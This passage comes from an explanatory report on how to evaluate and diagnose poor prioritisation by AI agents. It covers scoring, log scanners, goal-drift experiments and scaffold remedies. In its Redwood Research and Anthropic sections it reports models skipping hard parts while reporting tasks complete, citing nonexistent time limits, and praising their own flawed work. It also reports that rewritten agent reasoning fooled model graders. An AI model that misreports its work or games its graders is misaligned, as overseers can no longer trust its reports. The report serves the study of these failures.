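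compared with $200 from letters alone. Trying the telephone is clearly right, yet 70% of the time it wastes an hour, and a rater who knew this would probably mark it down. With only one hour left, the same test is worth $18 and a letter-writing hour $20, so the agent should no longer try it. Experts therefore need to know how much of the budget remained, and should include the value of what the agent might learn.

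They should also be able to say that a quick check would have changed the decision, as in the search for the contact list o3 invented.

An agent's own account of its work can mislead a model grader. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting only the agents' reasoning, with their actions unchanged, raised model graders' false positive rates by up to 90%. The grader should therefore judge the actions and tool outputs first, and use the agent's reasoning only as evidence of what it believed. This matters most when the evaluator is looking for idle drift.

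*BabelJudge* (2026) warns that model judges can give a longer record a higher score whether or not the extra steps add anything. That bias would be particularly harmful here because the evaluator is trying to find needless steps. Dubois and colleagues note that models may also score their own output, or that of similar models, more favourably. A grader from a developer other than the agent's is therefore safer.

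### Turning the ratings into a score

The next table shows one expert's ratings of an invented ten-hour fundraising run. The expert thinks the first two activities were the best use of their hours and that the agent should have spent the other six hours writing more letters. Those hours would have raised $25, $20, $15, $10, $6 and $4 in turn.

| Activity | Hours | Share of time | Expected value | Same hours spent on letters | Value forgone |
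|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to past donors | 3 | 30% | $140 | | $0 |
| Trying a new forum | 1 | 10% | $30 | | $0 |
| Formatting a spreadsheet | 4 | 40% | $10 | $70 | $60 |
| Checking the inbox | 2 | 20% | $5 | $10 | $5 |

The agent's allocation was worth $185 and the expert's $250. The value forgone is $65, so the agent achieved 74% of what the expert thought possible.

Rating each activity separately can exaggerate this loss. Comparing the two hours spent on the inbox with the best two hours of extra letters, worth $45, gives a loss of $40. Adding the $60 loss from the spreadsheet makes $100, but this counts the same two hours of letters twice. To avoid this, the evaluator has to reassign all the wasted hours together.

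The order in which the evaluator reassigns the activities affects each activity's share of the total, but not the total itself. Starting with the inbox would attribute $40 to it and $25 to the spreadsheet. The evaluator can therefore report $65 as the combined cost, but shouldn't claim that the spreadsheet alone cost $60.

Each expert's ratings should produce a separate total. If three experts arrive at $20, $65 and $90, the range is more informative than the average of $58. Wide disagreement may mean that the raters' instructions were vague, or that the decision was hard and the agent deserves the benefit of the doubt.

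### Repeating the run

One run can't distinguish a habit from an accident, which is also the main weakness of the AI Village's single copies. Suppose a failure occurs in a share $r$ of runs, and reviewers notice it in a share $s$ of the runs where it occurs. The chance that $n$ runs produce no finding is

$$(1 - rs)^n$$

If reviewers notice 80% of failures, they need about 75 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number, and about 120 for an automated reviewer that notices half the failures. With the first group of reviewers, three clean runs rule out only failure rates above 79%, so they provide almost no support for a claim that an agent "doesn't get stuck".

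Few people can afford 75 runs at $1,000 each. A cheaper option is to save the agent's state at an important decision, restart it from there 20 times and count how often it makes the same choice. This shows whether the choice is typical of the agent in that situation, but not how often the agent would get into it, so a few complete runs are still necessary.

### Using models to read the logs

A single task can produce between 100 million and a billion tokens, far more than people can read. Evaluators therefore use scanners, which are programs or language models that search logs for a particular pattern. Scanners' accuracy varies widely.

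Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four flaws in benchmarks and compared them with human grades on logs that they had not used during development. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a scanner finds, and specificity is the share of clean logs that it leaves unflagged. F1 combines sensitivity $S$ with precision $P$, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P + S}$$

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 sensitivity | GPT-5.4 specificity | GPT-5.4 F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 F1 |
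|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could guess the answer | 93% | 86% | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Agent could reach the answer without doing the task | 70% | 84% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 97% | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Broken tools | 74% | 89% | 0.27 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.4 found about three-quarters of the broken tools, but judging by its F1 score, only about one in six of its flags was correct. Failed commands are common in agents' logs, and deciding whether a failure mattered often required knowledge of the test's design that the scanner lacked. In one benchmark, for example, the designers had left software packages uninstalled so that the agent would have to install them. A scanner for low-value work would probably have similar trouble, because the log doesn't list what else the agent could have done.

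The human grades aren't a perfect standard either. The graders could see the scanners' output for these logs, which may have increased their agreement with it.

At the other extreme, Dubois and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 for a scanner that detects when an agent refuses a task, tested on 400 samples labelled by one researcher. Refusals are usually explicit, although a search for words such as "sorry" had missed some. The researchers still had to expand their definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. An evaluator studying when agents give up would want to separate those cases from real refusals.

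Judging who had an idea is harder than spotting a refusal. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of conversations between people and an AI agent, one model failed to match human raters on two rare labels that depended on whether an idea came from the person or the agent. A more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, passed. An evaluator faces the same question when deciding whether to credit the agent or a staff member for a good change of direction.

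Scanners are therefore most useful for finding passages that people should read. Ordinary software can find long stretches without useful actions, repeated errors and files that the agent never reopened. A language model can flag more passages, if it must quote the text behind each flag. People should also read a random sample of unflagged passages to find out what the scanner misses.

### Separating choosing from doing

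Even a careful score of this kind relies on experts' guesses about what each activity would have achieved. Comparing logs of failed and successful runs doesn't avoid this problem. Gao and colleagues found that coding agents submitted a repair after writing that they couldn't verify it in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. The difference could easily be chance, and even if it were real, hard tasks might cause both the failures and the missing checks. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims unless an experiment, or something close to one, supports them.

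An experiment could cross the choice of tasks with their execution. The agent and an expert would each write a task list for the same goal and budget, including how long to spend on each task. The agent and an expert would then each carry out both lists. This is a proposal rather than an established method, though TasteVal already does part of it for research, since the same agent runs the experiments no matter who chooses them.

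Here are invented results, in dollars raised:

| | Agent does the work | Expert does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's task list | 120 | 195 |
| Expert's task list | 180 | 270 |

The total loss is 270 − 120 = 150. Replacing the agent's list first adds 60, and replacing its execution then adds 90. In the other order, replacing the execution adds 75 and replacing the list adds 75. Selection loss is therefore 60 or 75, depending on the order, because a good list adds more value when it is carried out well.

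Neither order is more correct, so a reasonable summary is the average. Write $V_{EA}$ for the result of the expert's list with the agent's execution, and label the other results in the same way. Then

$$\text{selection loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(V_{EA} - V_{AA}) + (V_{EE} - V_{AE})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(60 + 75) = 67.5$$

$$\text{execution loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(V_{AE} - V_{AA}) + (V_{EE} - V_{EA})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(75 + 90) = 82.5$$

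In this example, the agent's developer would gain somewhat more from improving how it works than from improving what it chooses, though both matter.

The two losses differ by 15, which is the difference between the two mixed results, 195 and 180. Someone who only wants to know which loss is larger can therefore skip the other two conditions, but that comparison needs many runs. If results vary with a standard deviation of 40, four runs of each condition give the selection loss a standard error of 20 and the difference between the losses a standard error of 28. That would be enough to detect a substantial selection loss, but not to establish that execution loss was larger.

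Both lists should have the same level of detail. If the expert's list says "email these 12 people and mention last year's appeal", it contains some of the execution. The people writing the lists should also know who will do the work, because an agent that can barely use a website is right to avoid tasks that depend on that website.

A list written on the first day also prevents the agent from changing its priorities later. For longer runs, the agent or expert who wrote the list could revise it at fixed times after reading a factual report of progress. In fundraising, the same donors won't give four times, so each condition needs its own comparable group of donors. A simulated business avoids this problem because researchers can restart it. In any setting, the result measures the agent's loss relative to this expert, who may also have chosen badly.

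### Checking someone else's claim

Anyone who claims that an agent prioritises well or badly should be able to answer the questions below. If they lack good answers to the first three, their claim may not be about the agent's priorities.

1. What better option did the agent have at the time, with the same budget?
2. Who made the choice? Look for instructions, scaffold settings and staff messages that directed the agent towards the activity or away from it.
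3. Would a more skilful agent have succeeded with the same plan? If so, much of the loss is probably execution loss.
4. When did the evaluator decide what counted as value? A definition that appears only in the final report may have been shaped by the result.
5. Does the evidence come from the action log or from the agent's own summary?
6. Does the reported share of time or money refer to something that was scarce?
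7. Did the judges know how the run ended, and did they allow for the value of finding things out?
8. How closely did independent judges agree? If a model did the judging, ask for its error rates on similar logs, for this particular kind of behaviour.
9. How many runs were there, and in how many did the behaviour occur? If the claim describes one episode, ask how the evaluator came to choose it.
10. How did a simple rule, a person or another agent do with the same tools and budget?
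11. Can outsiders read the logs? If they can't, they have to take the answers to most of these questions on trust.

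## Finding out why an agent chose low-value work

An evaluator may know that an agent lost value by choosing the wrong work without knowing why it made that choice. The reason matters because different causes need different remedies. If an agent spends a day on a spreadsheet because its notes contain a false statement, someone can correct the notes, but that won't help if the cause is that its training never rewarded good judgement about vague goals.

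A log rarely shows why an agent chose low-value work, since several causes could lead to the same choice. To find the cause, the evaluator has to change one part of the run and see whether the agent's choice changes. The cheapest method is again to restart the agent from a saved state, 20 times as it was and 20 times with one change. Suppose the agent makes the poor choice in 16 of the unchanged runs. If it does so in only 6 of the changed runs, the change almost certainly mattered, but a drop to 12 could easily be due to chance.

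| Possible cause | Change that would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training favoured work that is easy to check | Tell the agent exactly how its work will be scored | Observation |
| The agent can set priorities when asked, but doesn't while working | Ask a copy what it would do next | Experiments |
| The scaffold pushes it towards the activity | Change one setting, or use another scaffold | Experiments with mixed results |
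| The goal loses influence as the record of the run grows | Shorten the record, or repeat the goal | Experiments on goal drift, the most detailed on older models |
| Its memory contains a mistake | Correct the mistake, or start a fresh copy | Observation, and a related experiment |
| Other agents passed on a false belief or a habit | Run the agent alone | Observation, and a related experiment |

Causes can also combine. An agent may read a false claim in another agent's message and record it in its own notes, so removing the other agent later would make no difference.

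### Training on work that is easy to check

Developers train models partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding good results. Tasks that software can grade are the easiest to use. Deciding what is worth doing is much harder to grade, so models may get little practice at it.

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a short essay based largely on its author's experience at METR, starts from a similar explanation. Models probably train on more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to create and use less computing power. The essay then asks what makes long tasks harder for the resulting models, and suggests five answers:

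- Long tasks need more judgement. A one-minute coding task may be a ten-line function with an obvious right answer, while a month-long one may involve finding out what a client wants.
- They need specialist knowledge that is hard to look up. The author doubts that this explains METR's results, since models know the relevant fields well, but thinks it could matter in other work.
- They take more steps, and each step carries a small risk of failure. The author is sure that this is part of the explanation. The simplest version predicts a constant failure rate, however, and agents' failure rate actually falls as a task goes on.
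- They take models into unfamiliar territory. A model that trained on short tasks may be less competent deep into a long one, and may start to imitate its own earlier mistakes. The author expects simple versions of this idea to fail as well.
- They require an agent to manage time and resources. Models often misjudge how long their work takes and persist with failing approaches. The author thinks that people neglect this explanation.

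Of these, poor judgement and poor time management are failures of prioritisation. Fatal errors and a lack of specialist knowledge are execution losses. An agent with a 1% risk of a fatal error at each step would finish 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks, even if it always chose the right step. The essay reports no experiment that separates the five, and its author wrote it very quickly, so it is best read as a list of possible explanations.

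Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, gives more detailed observations, mainly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models tended to skip parts that were difficult or where it was hard to see whether the work had been done, then describe the job as finished. The author once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility.

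The model had done much of the visible work but left out the step that would have made it useful. The author saw a similar pattern in testing, where models preferred narrow tests that were likely to pass and avoided checking whether the whole program worked.

In a post, Redwood Research guesses that graders in training probably rewarded hard-to-check work for looking complete. A model could then have learned to leave out the parts where failure would be obvious. Redwood also suggests there may be a partly separate reason why models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks.

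The author used the models on unusually hard tasks, often in long unsupervised runs, so ordinary users probably see these problems less often. Newer models have since appeared. The author was about 70% confident that the behaviour would be much rarer within a year on comparably hard tasks, but expected it to persist where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

An agent may choose low-value work because its judgement is weak or because it favours work that looks successful. An evaluator can try to tell which by giving the agent the same goal with and without an exact scoring rule. If the agent's judgement is weak, the rule should improve its choices generally. If the agent favours work that looks successful, its choices should improve mainly on the parts that the rule makes easy to check. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5 did worse when the researchers hid the scoring method, which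 fits weak judgement, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People would probably do worse with a vague goal too, so the test needs a human comparison.

To show that training caused the weakness, researchers would have to go further and compare two copies of a model trained on different tasks. Wang and Xu suggest one possible cause that such an experiment could test. Coding datasets present unrelated problems with separate rewards, so a tool that a model builds for one problem never helps with the next. They think this may be why models in AllocBench built tools too early, but they didn't test the idea.

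### Good judgement that goes unused

An agent may be able to set priorities but fail to do so while it works. AllocBench provides the clearest experimental evidence of this. The same models that waited when the task involved coloured balls built tools at the first opportunity when they had to write scripts.

Redwood Research's observations support this. When the author asked a model that had stopped early whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Another model wrote questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but they gave away one of the intermediate answers. It displayed a sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified it immediately when the author asked if there were any issues.

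But the author also found that models sometimes took a request to look for problems as a hint that there was one. In one case, a model repeatedly asked where the problem was when none existed.

To test whether an agent failed to use judgement it had, an evaluator can show a copy of the model the record up to the poor choice and ask what it would do with the next hour. The question shouldn't list options or suggest that anything has gone wrong. The evaluator should also ask the same question at points where the agent chose well. If the copy recommends a change of plan there too, it is probably reacting to the question. If it recommends better work only where the agent went wrong, the agent had judgement it wasn't using.

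Some agents also see their remaining budget but don't act on it. In *$R^3$-Bench*, agents worked on six problems with a shared allowance of actions and could always see how many remained. Human annotators checked whether each agent changed its strategy in response to something it had learned. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs. GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 never did. Some of these runs may not have needed a change, but at least some of GPT-5.5's probably did, since it often missed problems it could have solved within the budget.

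### Pressure from the scaffold

A scaffold can cause low-value work directly, as the shortened checking interval did in the App Store run. Instructions can also cause it. A Redwood Research author gave Opus 4.6 a very thorough checklist to complete before stopping, and the model spent too much time on unproductive steps. Without one, it often skipped parts of the task. The author also found that models used a stated budget as an excuse to stop early, and sometimes cited time limits that didn't exist.

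If the scaffold is the cause, different models should misplace their effort in the same way when they use it, and the same model should behave differently in a different one. Running the model in another scaffold tests this, but it usually changes the tools, memory and instructions at once, so changing a single setting is more informative. For an agent that keeps checking for news, the evaluator could lengthen the interval between checks or add a command that lets the agent sleep until something happens.

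*$R^3$-Bench* includes an experiment of this kind. Three models worked under a tight budget with an added rule to attempt every problem briefly before taking a second action on any of them. In another version, the software also limited repeated checks of an answer that hadn't changed. The table shows the average number of problems solved out of six.

| Model and type of problem | No added rule | Try every problem first | Also limit repeated checks |
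|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, coding | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 |
| GLM-5.2, coding | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 |
| Hy-3, coding | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 |
| GLM-5.2, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 |
| Hy-3, mathematics | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, abstract reasoning | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 |
| GLM-5.2, abstract reasoning | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
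| Hy-3, abstract reasoning | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Both rules helped every model with coding, where a brief attempt produces error messages and test results that show which problems deserve more work. In the other subjects they sometimes made results worse, probably because a brief attempt used up actions and revealed little. The scaffold can therefore affect how an agent divides its effort. But an improvement under a new rule doesn't prove that the old scaffold caused the problem, because the rule may be compensating for a weakness in the model.

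### A goal that loses influence

An agent reads its goal at the start and may then add hundreds of thousands of tokens to its record. The goal could lose influence because it is far back in the text, or because the agent increasingly copies its own past behaviour.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied both possibilities in *Technical Report* and later published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which all date from 2024 and are now old. Each agent managed a fictional firm's investments with one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Each available share served only one of these goals. News articles and emails from stakeholders pushed the agent towards the goal it had not been given, but none contained an instruction to switch.

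The score compares the agent's purchases with those it made in a run without pressure. Let $\phi_b$ be the share of its budget that it invested in the right shares without pressure, and $\phi_e$ the share with it. The drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the agent invested 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it, its score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 runs.

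When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 simulated quarters, and agents told to minimise emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model. The effects of a vague prompt can therefore be mistaken for goal drift, so an evaluator should rule out a vague prompt first.

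In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a target. Agents drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling shares they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones.

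Arike and colleagues then changed the record to find out why:

- They replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the goal doesn't explain most of it.
- They replaced the agent's past actions with random sentences but kept the messages it had received. Drift increased with the number of these examples, which suggests that agents copied the pattern of their earlier replies.
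- They let GPT-4o mini continue from Sonnet's record, and Sonnet from GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less than usual and Sonnet drifted more, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

The evidence for copying is only suggestive. Most of the correlations between drift in the random-sentence test and drift in the original experiment weren't significant either. And the test measures whether an agent repeats nonsense, which isn't quite the same as continuing to pursue an old goal.

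Later results are more favourable. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in conversations levelled off, and that reminders of the goal made it settle at a lower level. This can happen if models partly correct themselves. In a hypothetical example, each turn removes 20% of the existing drift and adds 0.1, so drift settles at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Reminders that halve the addition lower this to 0.25.

Menon and colleagues repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, the models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters, but they did less well when the goal changed. In one test, the researchers rewrote the goal in an agent's instructions after 15 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal. With extended reasoning,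 Sonnet usually switched.

These experiments all measure goal drift rather than poor prioritisation, though copying past behaviour could plausibly cause both. An agent whose record contains 500 similar posts may write another because it is copying the pattern. This would fit the fixed routines in the Village's long run in 2026, but nobody has tested this explanation.

To find out why an agent keeps repeating itself, an evaluator could restart it with its past actions condensed into a short factual summary. In separate runs, the evaluator could repeat the goal at the end of the record, or lengthen the record with irrelevant text. If the summary helps and the irrelevant text does no harm, copying of past actions explains the repetition better than the length of the record does.

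Another possible cause is that the agent is nearing its context limit. A Redwood Research author found that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached its limit of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6, with a limit of a million, tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000. A fresh copy often did better at the remaining work. Training that penalised long attempts could produce this behaviour even if the goal still had as much influence as before. Changing the limit while keeping the record the same would help to distinguish this explanation from a loss of the goal's influence.

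### Mistakes from memory and from other agents

The takeover experiments by Menon and colleagues come closest to testing whether agents adopt a previous agent's bad habits. GPT-4o mini managed the investments for 30 quarters and drifted from its goal. A newer model then continued from the same record for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had shown almost no drift on their own, but after taking over they moved further from the goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

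In a harder version, GPT-4o mini first pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters. Only GPT-5.1 then recovered fully in every run. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but failed to sell the inherited shares. This failure resembles that of an agent that makes sensible new plans but leaves an old project running.

The results depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to rank patients, most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes. Menon and colleagues think this may be because the task was simpler, but the emergency runs may also have differed in length or in the values involved. The team ran each test only ten times for the investments and five times for the emergency department.

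Wording mattered here too. GPT-5 mini recovered consistently only when the instructions stated that the whole budget included shares it already held. Some apparent inheritance may therefore be the model's uncertainty about what the instructions require.

In these experiments, the new model received the old record as if it were its own. The experiments are therefore relevant to both memory and the influence of other agents, but they do not exactly reproduce either. A memory file usually contains short statements, such as the notes in which Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed the system for its own misclicks. Another agent's claim arrives as a message, as o3's invented contact list did. The evidence that such notes and messages misdirect real work is still observational.

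The simplest way to test whether an agent's memory caused a poor choice is to start a fresh copy with the same goal and remaining budget. But the fresh copy also loses useful knowledge, so it may do worse even if a mistake in the notes was harmful. A better test compares three versions: one with the original notes, one with no notes, and one with the original notes but the suspect statement corrected. If the correction alone changes the agent's choice, the statement was the cause. If only removing all the notes helps, the cause may be another mistake or the amount of text.

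Running an agent alone has a similar drawback, because it removes the other agents' help as well as their errors. The Village's solo trials, in which one agent was typically about as effective as the group, therefore don't show how much harm false beliefs did. An evaluator who suspects a particular message can correct it and replay the run with the other agents still present.

An agent can also be misled by how another agent presents its work. A Redwood Research author asked a model to combine several attempts at improving a score. One attempt had cheated, but the model didn't point this out clearly until the author asked. By then, it had spent time merging and adjusting worthless work. Separate reviewers also sometimes accepted exaggerated reports, occasionally even when the author had told them what kind of cheating to look for. To test for this, an evaluator can give a reviewer the same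 work with and without the report.

### Is prioritisation a separate skill?

If prioritisation is a separate skill, agents could get much better at individual tasks and still waste long runs. Otherwise, better performance on tasks that take a few days or weeks should carry over to large projects.

Prioritisation may be a separate skill, because long tasks require choices that short ones don't. As *5 Hypotheses* points out, a model can write a simple function without a plan, but in an eight-hour machine-learning experiment it has to divide its time and computing power. METR also tries to choose long tasks that don't split easily into short ones, so that a model can't succeed just by completing many small jobs.

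*$R^3$-Bench* offers the best experimental support. It gave models six problems and a shared budget of either 20% or 80% of what they would normally use. In 71 of 72 comparisons, dividing the same budget differently would have solved more problems on average. Confusion from seeing six problems together doesn't explain this, because when two of the models saw all six but had to solve only one, their success rate fell by just 1.1 percentage points on average.

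Models without tools often based how much output they gave each problem on the order of the problems. Under the tighter budget, the first problem received between 21% and 53% of the output, although the order was random and an equal share would have been 17%. Under the looser budget, at least three of the six models would have done better by dividing the budget equally.

Models with similar scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability differed about as much in how well they divided their budgets as models with very different scores. With so few models, this is weak evidence that budgeting skill is independent of general ability. The best division is an estimate made in hindsight, so the models' real losses were probably somewhat smaller than measured.

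A model may learn to divide its effort well in one kind of work but not in another. In the benchmark, with tools and the tighter budget, GPT-5.5 solved 1.8 of six abstract reasoning problems but could have solved 4.9 by dividing its effort better, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved almost as many as its budget allowed. On coding problems, GPT-5.5 came close to its best possible result, while Opus solved 2.2 problems out of a possible 3.6.

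By contrast, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR employee, observes that several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and teams almost always divide projects that take years. Most large software projects may therefore be bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks.

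If that is right, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size. Manager agents would divide the project, workers would complete the parts, and good records would replace any one agent's memory of the whole. Agents could also write far more documentation than human teams do. Agents have already written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although both had very precise specifications.

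Planned Obsolescence also gives reasons why this might not fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding its overall purpose, which written tasks don't completely capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. The manager would then have a long task that requires judgement, so the original problem would remain.

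The post describes a colleague's proposal for measuring the difference, which is to judge a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person. If large projects are mostly bundles, the length of task that agents can complete, measured in one person's time, should start to grow faster than exponentially. METR's existing tasks can't show this clearly, because the estimates are too uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Even if growth did speed up, the reason might be that agents had become better at setting priorities.

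An experiment with managers would be more decisive. Researchers could give the same worker agents and budget to two managers, an experienced person and a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks. Each would run several large projects, some with a detailed specification and some with only a broad goal. If large projects are mostly bundles of smaller tasks, the model should do nearly as well as the person on both kinds of project. If prioritisation is a separate skill, the model should do worse, and the gap should persist in later models even as they improve at individual tasks.

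The gap seems likely to be small on the specified projects, where the specification already sets many of the priorities, and larger on projects with only a broad goal. Kirgis and colleagues tested research agents that had only a question to work from, and the agents settled on poor approaches within hours.

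## Changing an agent's priorities and checking the result

Most remedies for poor priorities change the scaffold, the instructions or the people around the model rather than the model itself. The simplest adds a few lines to the text the agent reads, while the most demanding need people to keep watching the agent or a developer to retrain the model. Several seem to work, but it is hard to tell how much any one change achieved because developers often changed many things at once or spent far more on the improved version.

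### Showing the agent its remaining budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple addition called Budget Tracker on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. After each tool call, Budget Tracker shows the agent how many searches and page visits it has used and how many remain. At the start, it also gives brief advice on how to use the tools when a lot or a little of the budget is left.

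The researchers tested the tracker with three models on three sets of questions, allowing 100 uses of each tool per question. Average accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Each average comes from only three runs, and some of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. But nine gains out of nine would be unlikely if the tracker had no effect. The models, which include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

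The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching.

| Tracker | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

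Liu and colleagues emphasise the last two rows, where the tracker gives about the same accuracy for 31% less money, but those rows have different limits. With the same limit of ten, the agent with the tracker opened almost twice as many pages as the agent without it. It spent 1.6 cents more per question and its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher, so each additional correct answer cost about 64 cents. Raising the limit to 100 without the tracker cost about $2 for each additional correct answer. The tracker therefore seems to have helped the agent spend the extra money better, though the comparison doesn't show whether the running count or the advice made the difference.

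An agent that can see its budget may still ignore it, as GPT-5.5 did in *$R^3$-Bench*. Better models may not solve this, because Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how well models did their tasks and how well they estimated their budgets.

Other methods build the budget into the scaffold's decisions. Liu and colleagues' larger system, BATS, keeps a plan of tried and untried steps. When the agent proposes an answer, a checker decides whether to accept it, continue with the same approach or switch to another, based partly on the remaining budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.6% on BrowseComp with BATS and 12.6% without it. The plain agent often stopped early, so the researchers also let it make repeated attempts until it had used the same budget, then took its most common answer. BATS still did better at every budget they tested.

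The method in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks the remaining tool calls and tokens while it searches through possible next steps. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) applies a similar idea to programs that a model improves over many rounds. Of two equally large improvements, it gives more credit to the one that used less of the budget, and it adjusts the credit as the budget runs down. Better results with these methods show that the whole system allocates its budget better, but the model on its own may be no better at it.

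### Giving it an ordered task list

A list of tasks can keep an agent from attempting everything at once or finishing too soon. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes both failures in Claude Opus 4.5 when it was building a copy of Anthropic's chat website over many sessions. In some runs, the agent started too much and ran out of context, leaving half-built features that it had to make sense of in the next session. In others, it saw in a later session that a lot already worked and declared the job done.

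Anthropic's solution starts with a session that only prepares the work. The model expands the request into a file of more than 200 features, each with a description and steps for testing it, and marks them all as failing. It also creates a progress log and a script that starts the website.

Each later session begins with no memory of the earlier ones. The agent reads the log and the recent code changes, checks that the basic website still works, and picks the highest-priority feature that still fails. It works on that feature alone and tests it in a browser as a user would. It may mark the feature as passing only after this test, and it may not delete or rewrite the tests. Anthropic stores the feature list as JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to make improper changes to JSON than to an ordinary text file. The agent ends the session by saving its code and updating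 the log.

The agent marks its own work, so the check's reliability depends on the agent's tests. Without explicit instructions, Claude sometimes tested parts of the code and missed that the feature as a whole didn't work. Anthropic says browser tests helped a lot, but the agent couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts, so features that used them tended to have more bugs. Anthropic gives no success rates or comparison runs for the method.

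A list moves the choice of priorities from the working agent to whoever writes the list. Here, the writer was the same model with a different opening prompt. The job suited this approach because the original website shows what a copy needs. Someone listing tasks for "raise money for charity" would first have to decide whether to write to donors or hold an event, which is the decision the agent found difficult. Anthropic's published sample entry also has no field for a feature's value or cost. If the order of the list doesn't reflect value either, an agent may spend as long on a rarely used button as on sending messages.

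In a follow-up, Anthropic had a planner write the list and a separate evaluator check the work, partly because agents tend to praise their own work. An engineer asked both this system and a single agent for a program for making retro video games. The planner turned the one-sentence request into 16 features. Before each stage, the building agent and the evaluator agreed on what would count as finished, and one stage had 27 criteria. Games made with the system's program were playable, but characters in the single agent's version didn't respond to any input.

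However, the full system cost more than 20 times as much. For the same money, the single agent could have made 20 attempts, some of which might have worked. The engineer ran each version once and judged the results personally. The evaluator also needed several rounds of correction, because at first it found real faults but then gave reasons to approve the work anyway.

The engineer then removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the planner, the agent built a less complete program. Dividing the work into stages was unnecessary with Claude Opus 4.6, and the evaluator helped mainly with tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. Removing one part at a time is a sensible way to find out which parts matter, but the model also changed during the tests, which makes the results less clear.

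A remedy can also become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic's scaffold regularly started a fresh copy. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer removed the restarts. The Redwood Research author still saw Opus 4.5 stop just short of its context limit on unusually hard tasks, so the need for restarts may depend on the task. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same example to argue that developers should keep questioning the assumptions about model limitations built into their scaffolds.

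### Dividing work among several agents

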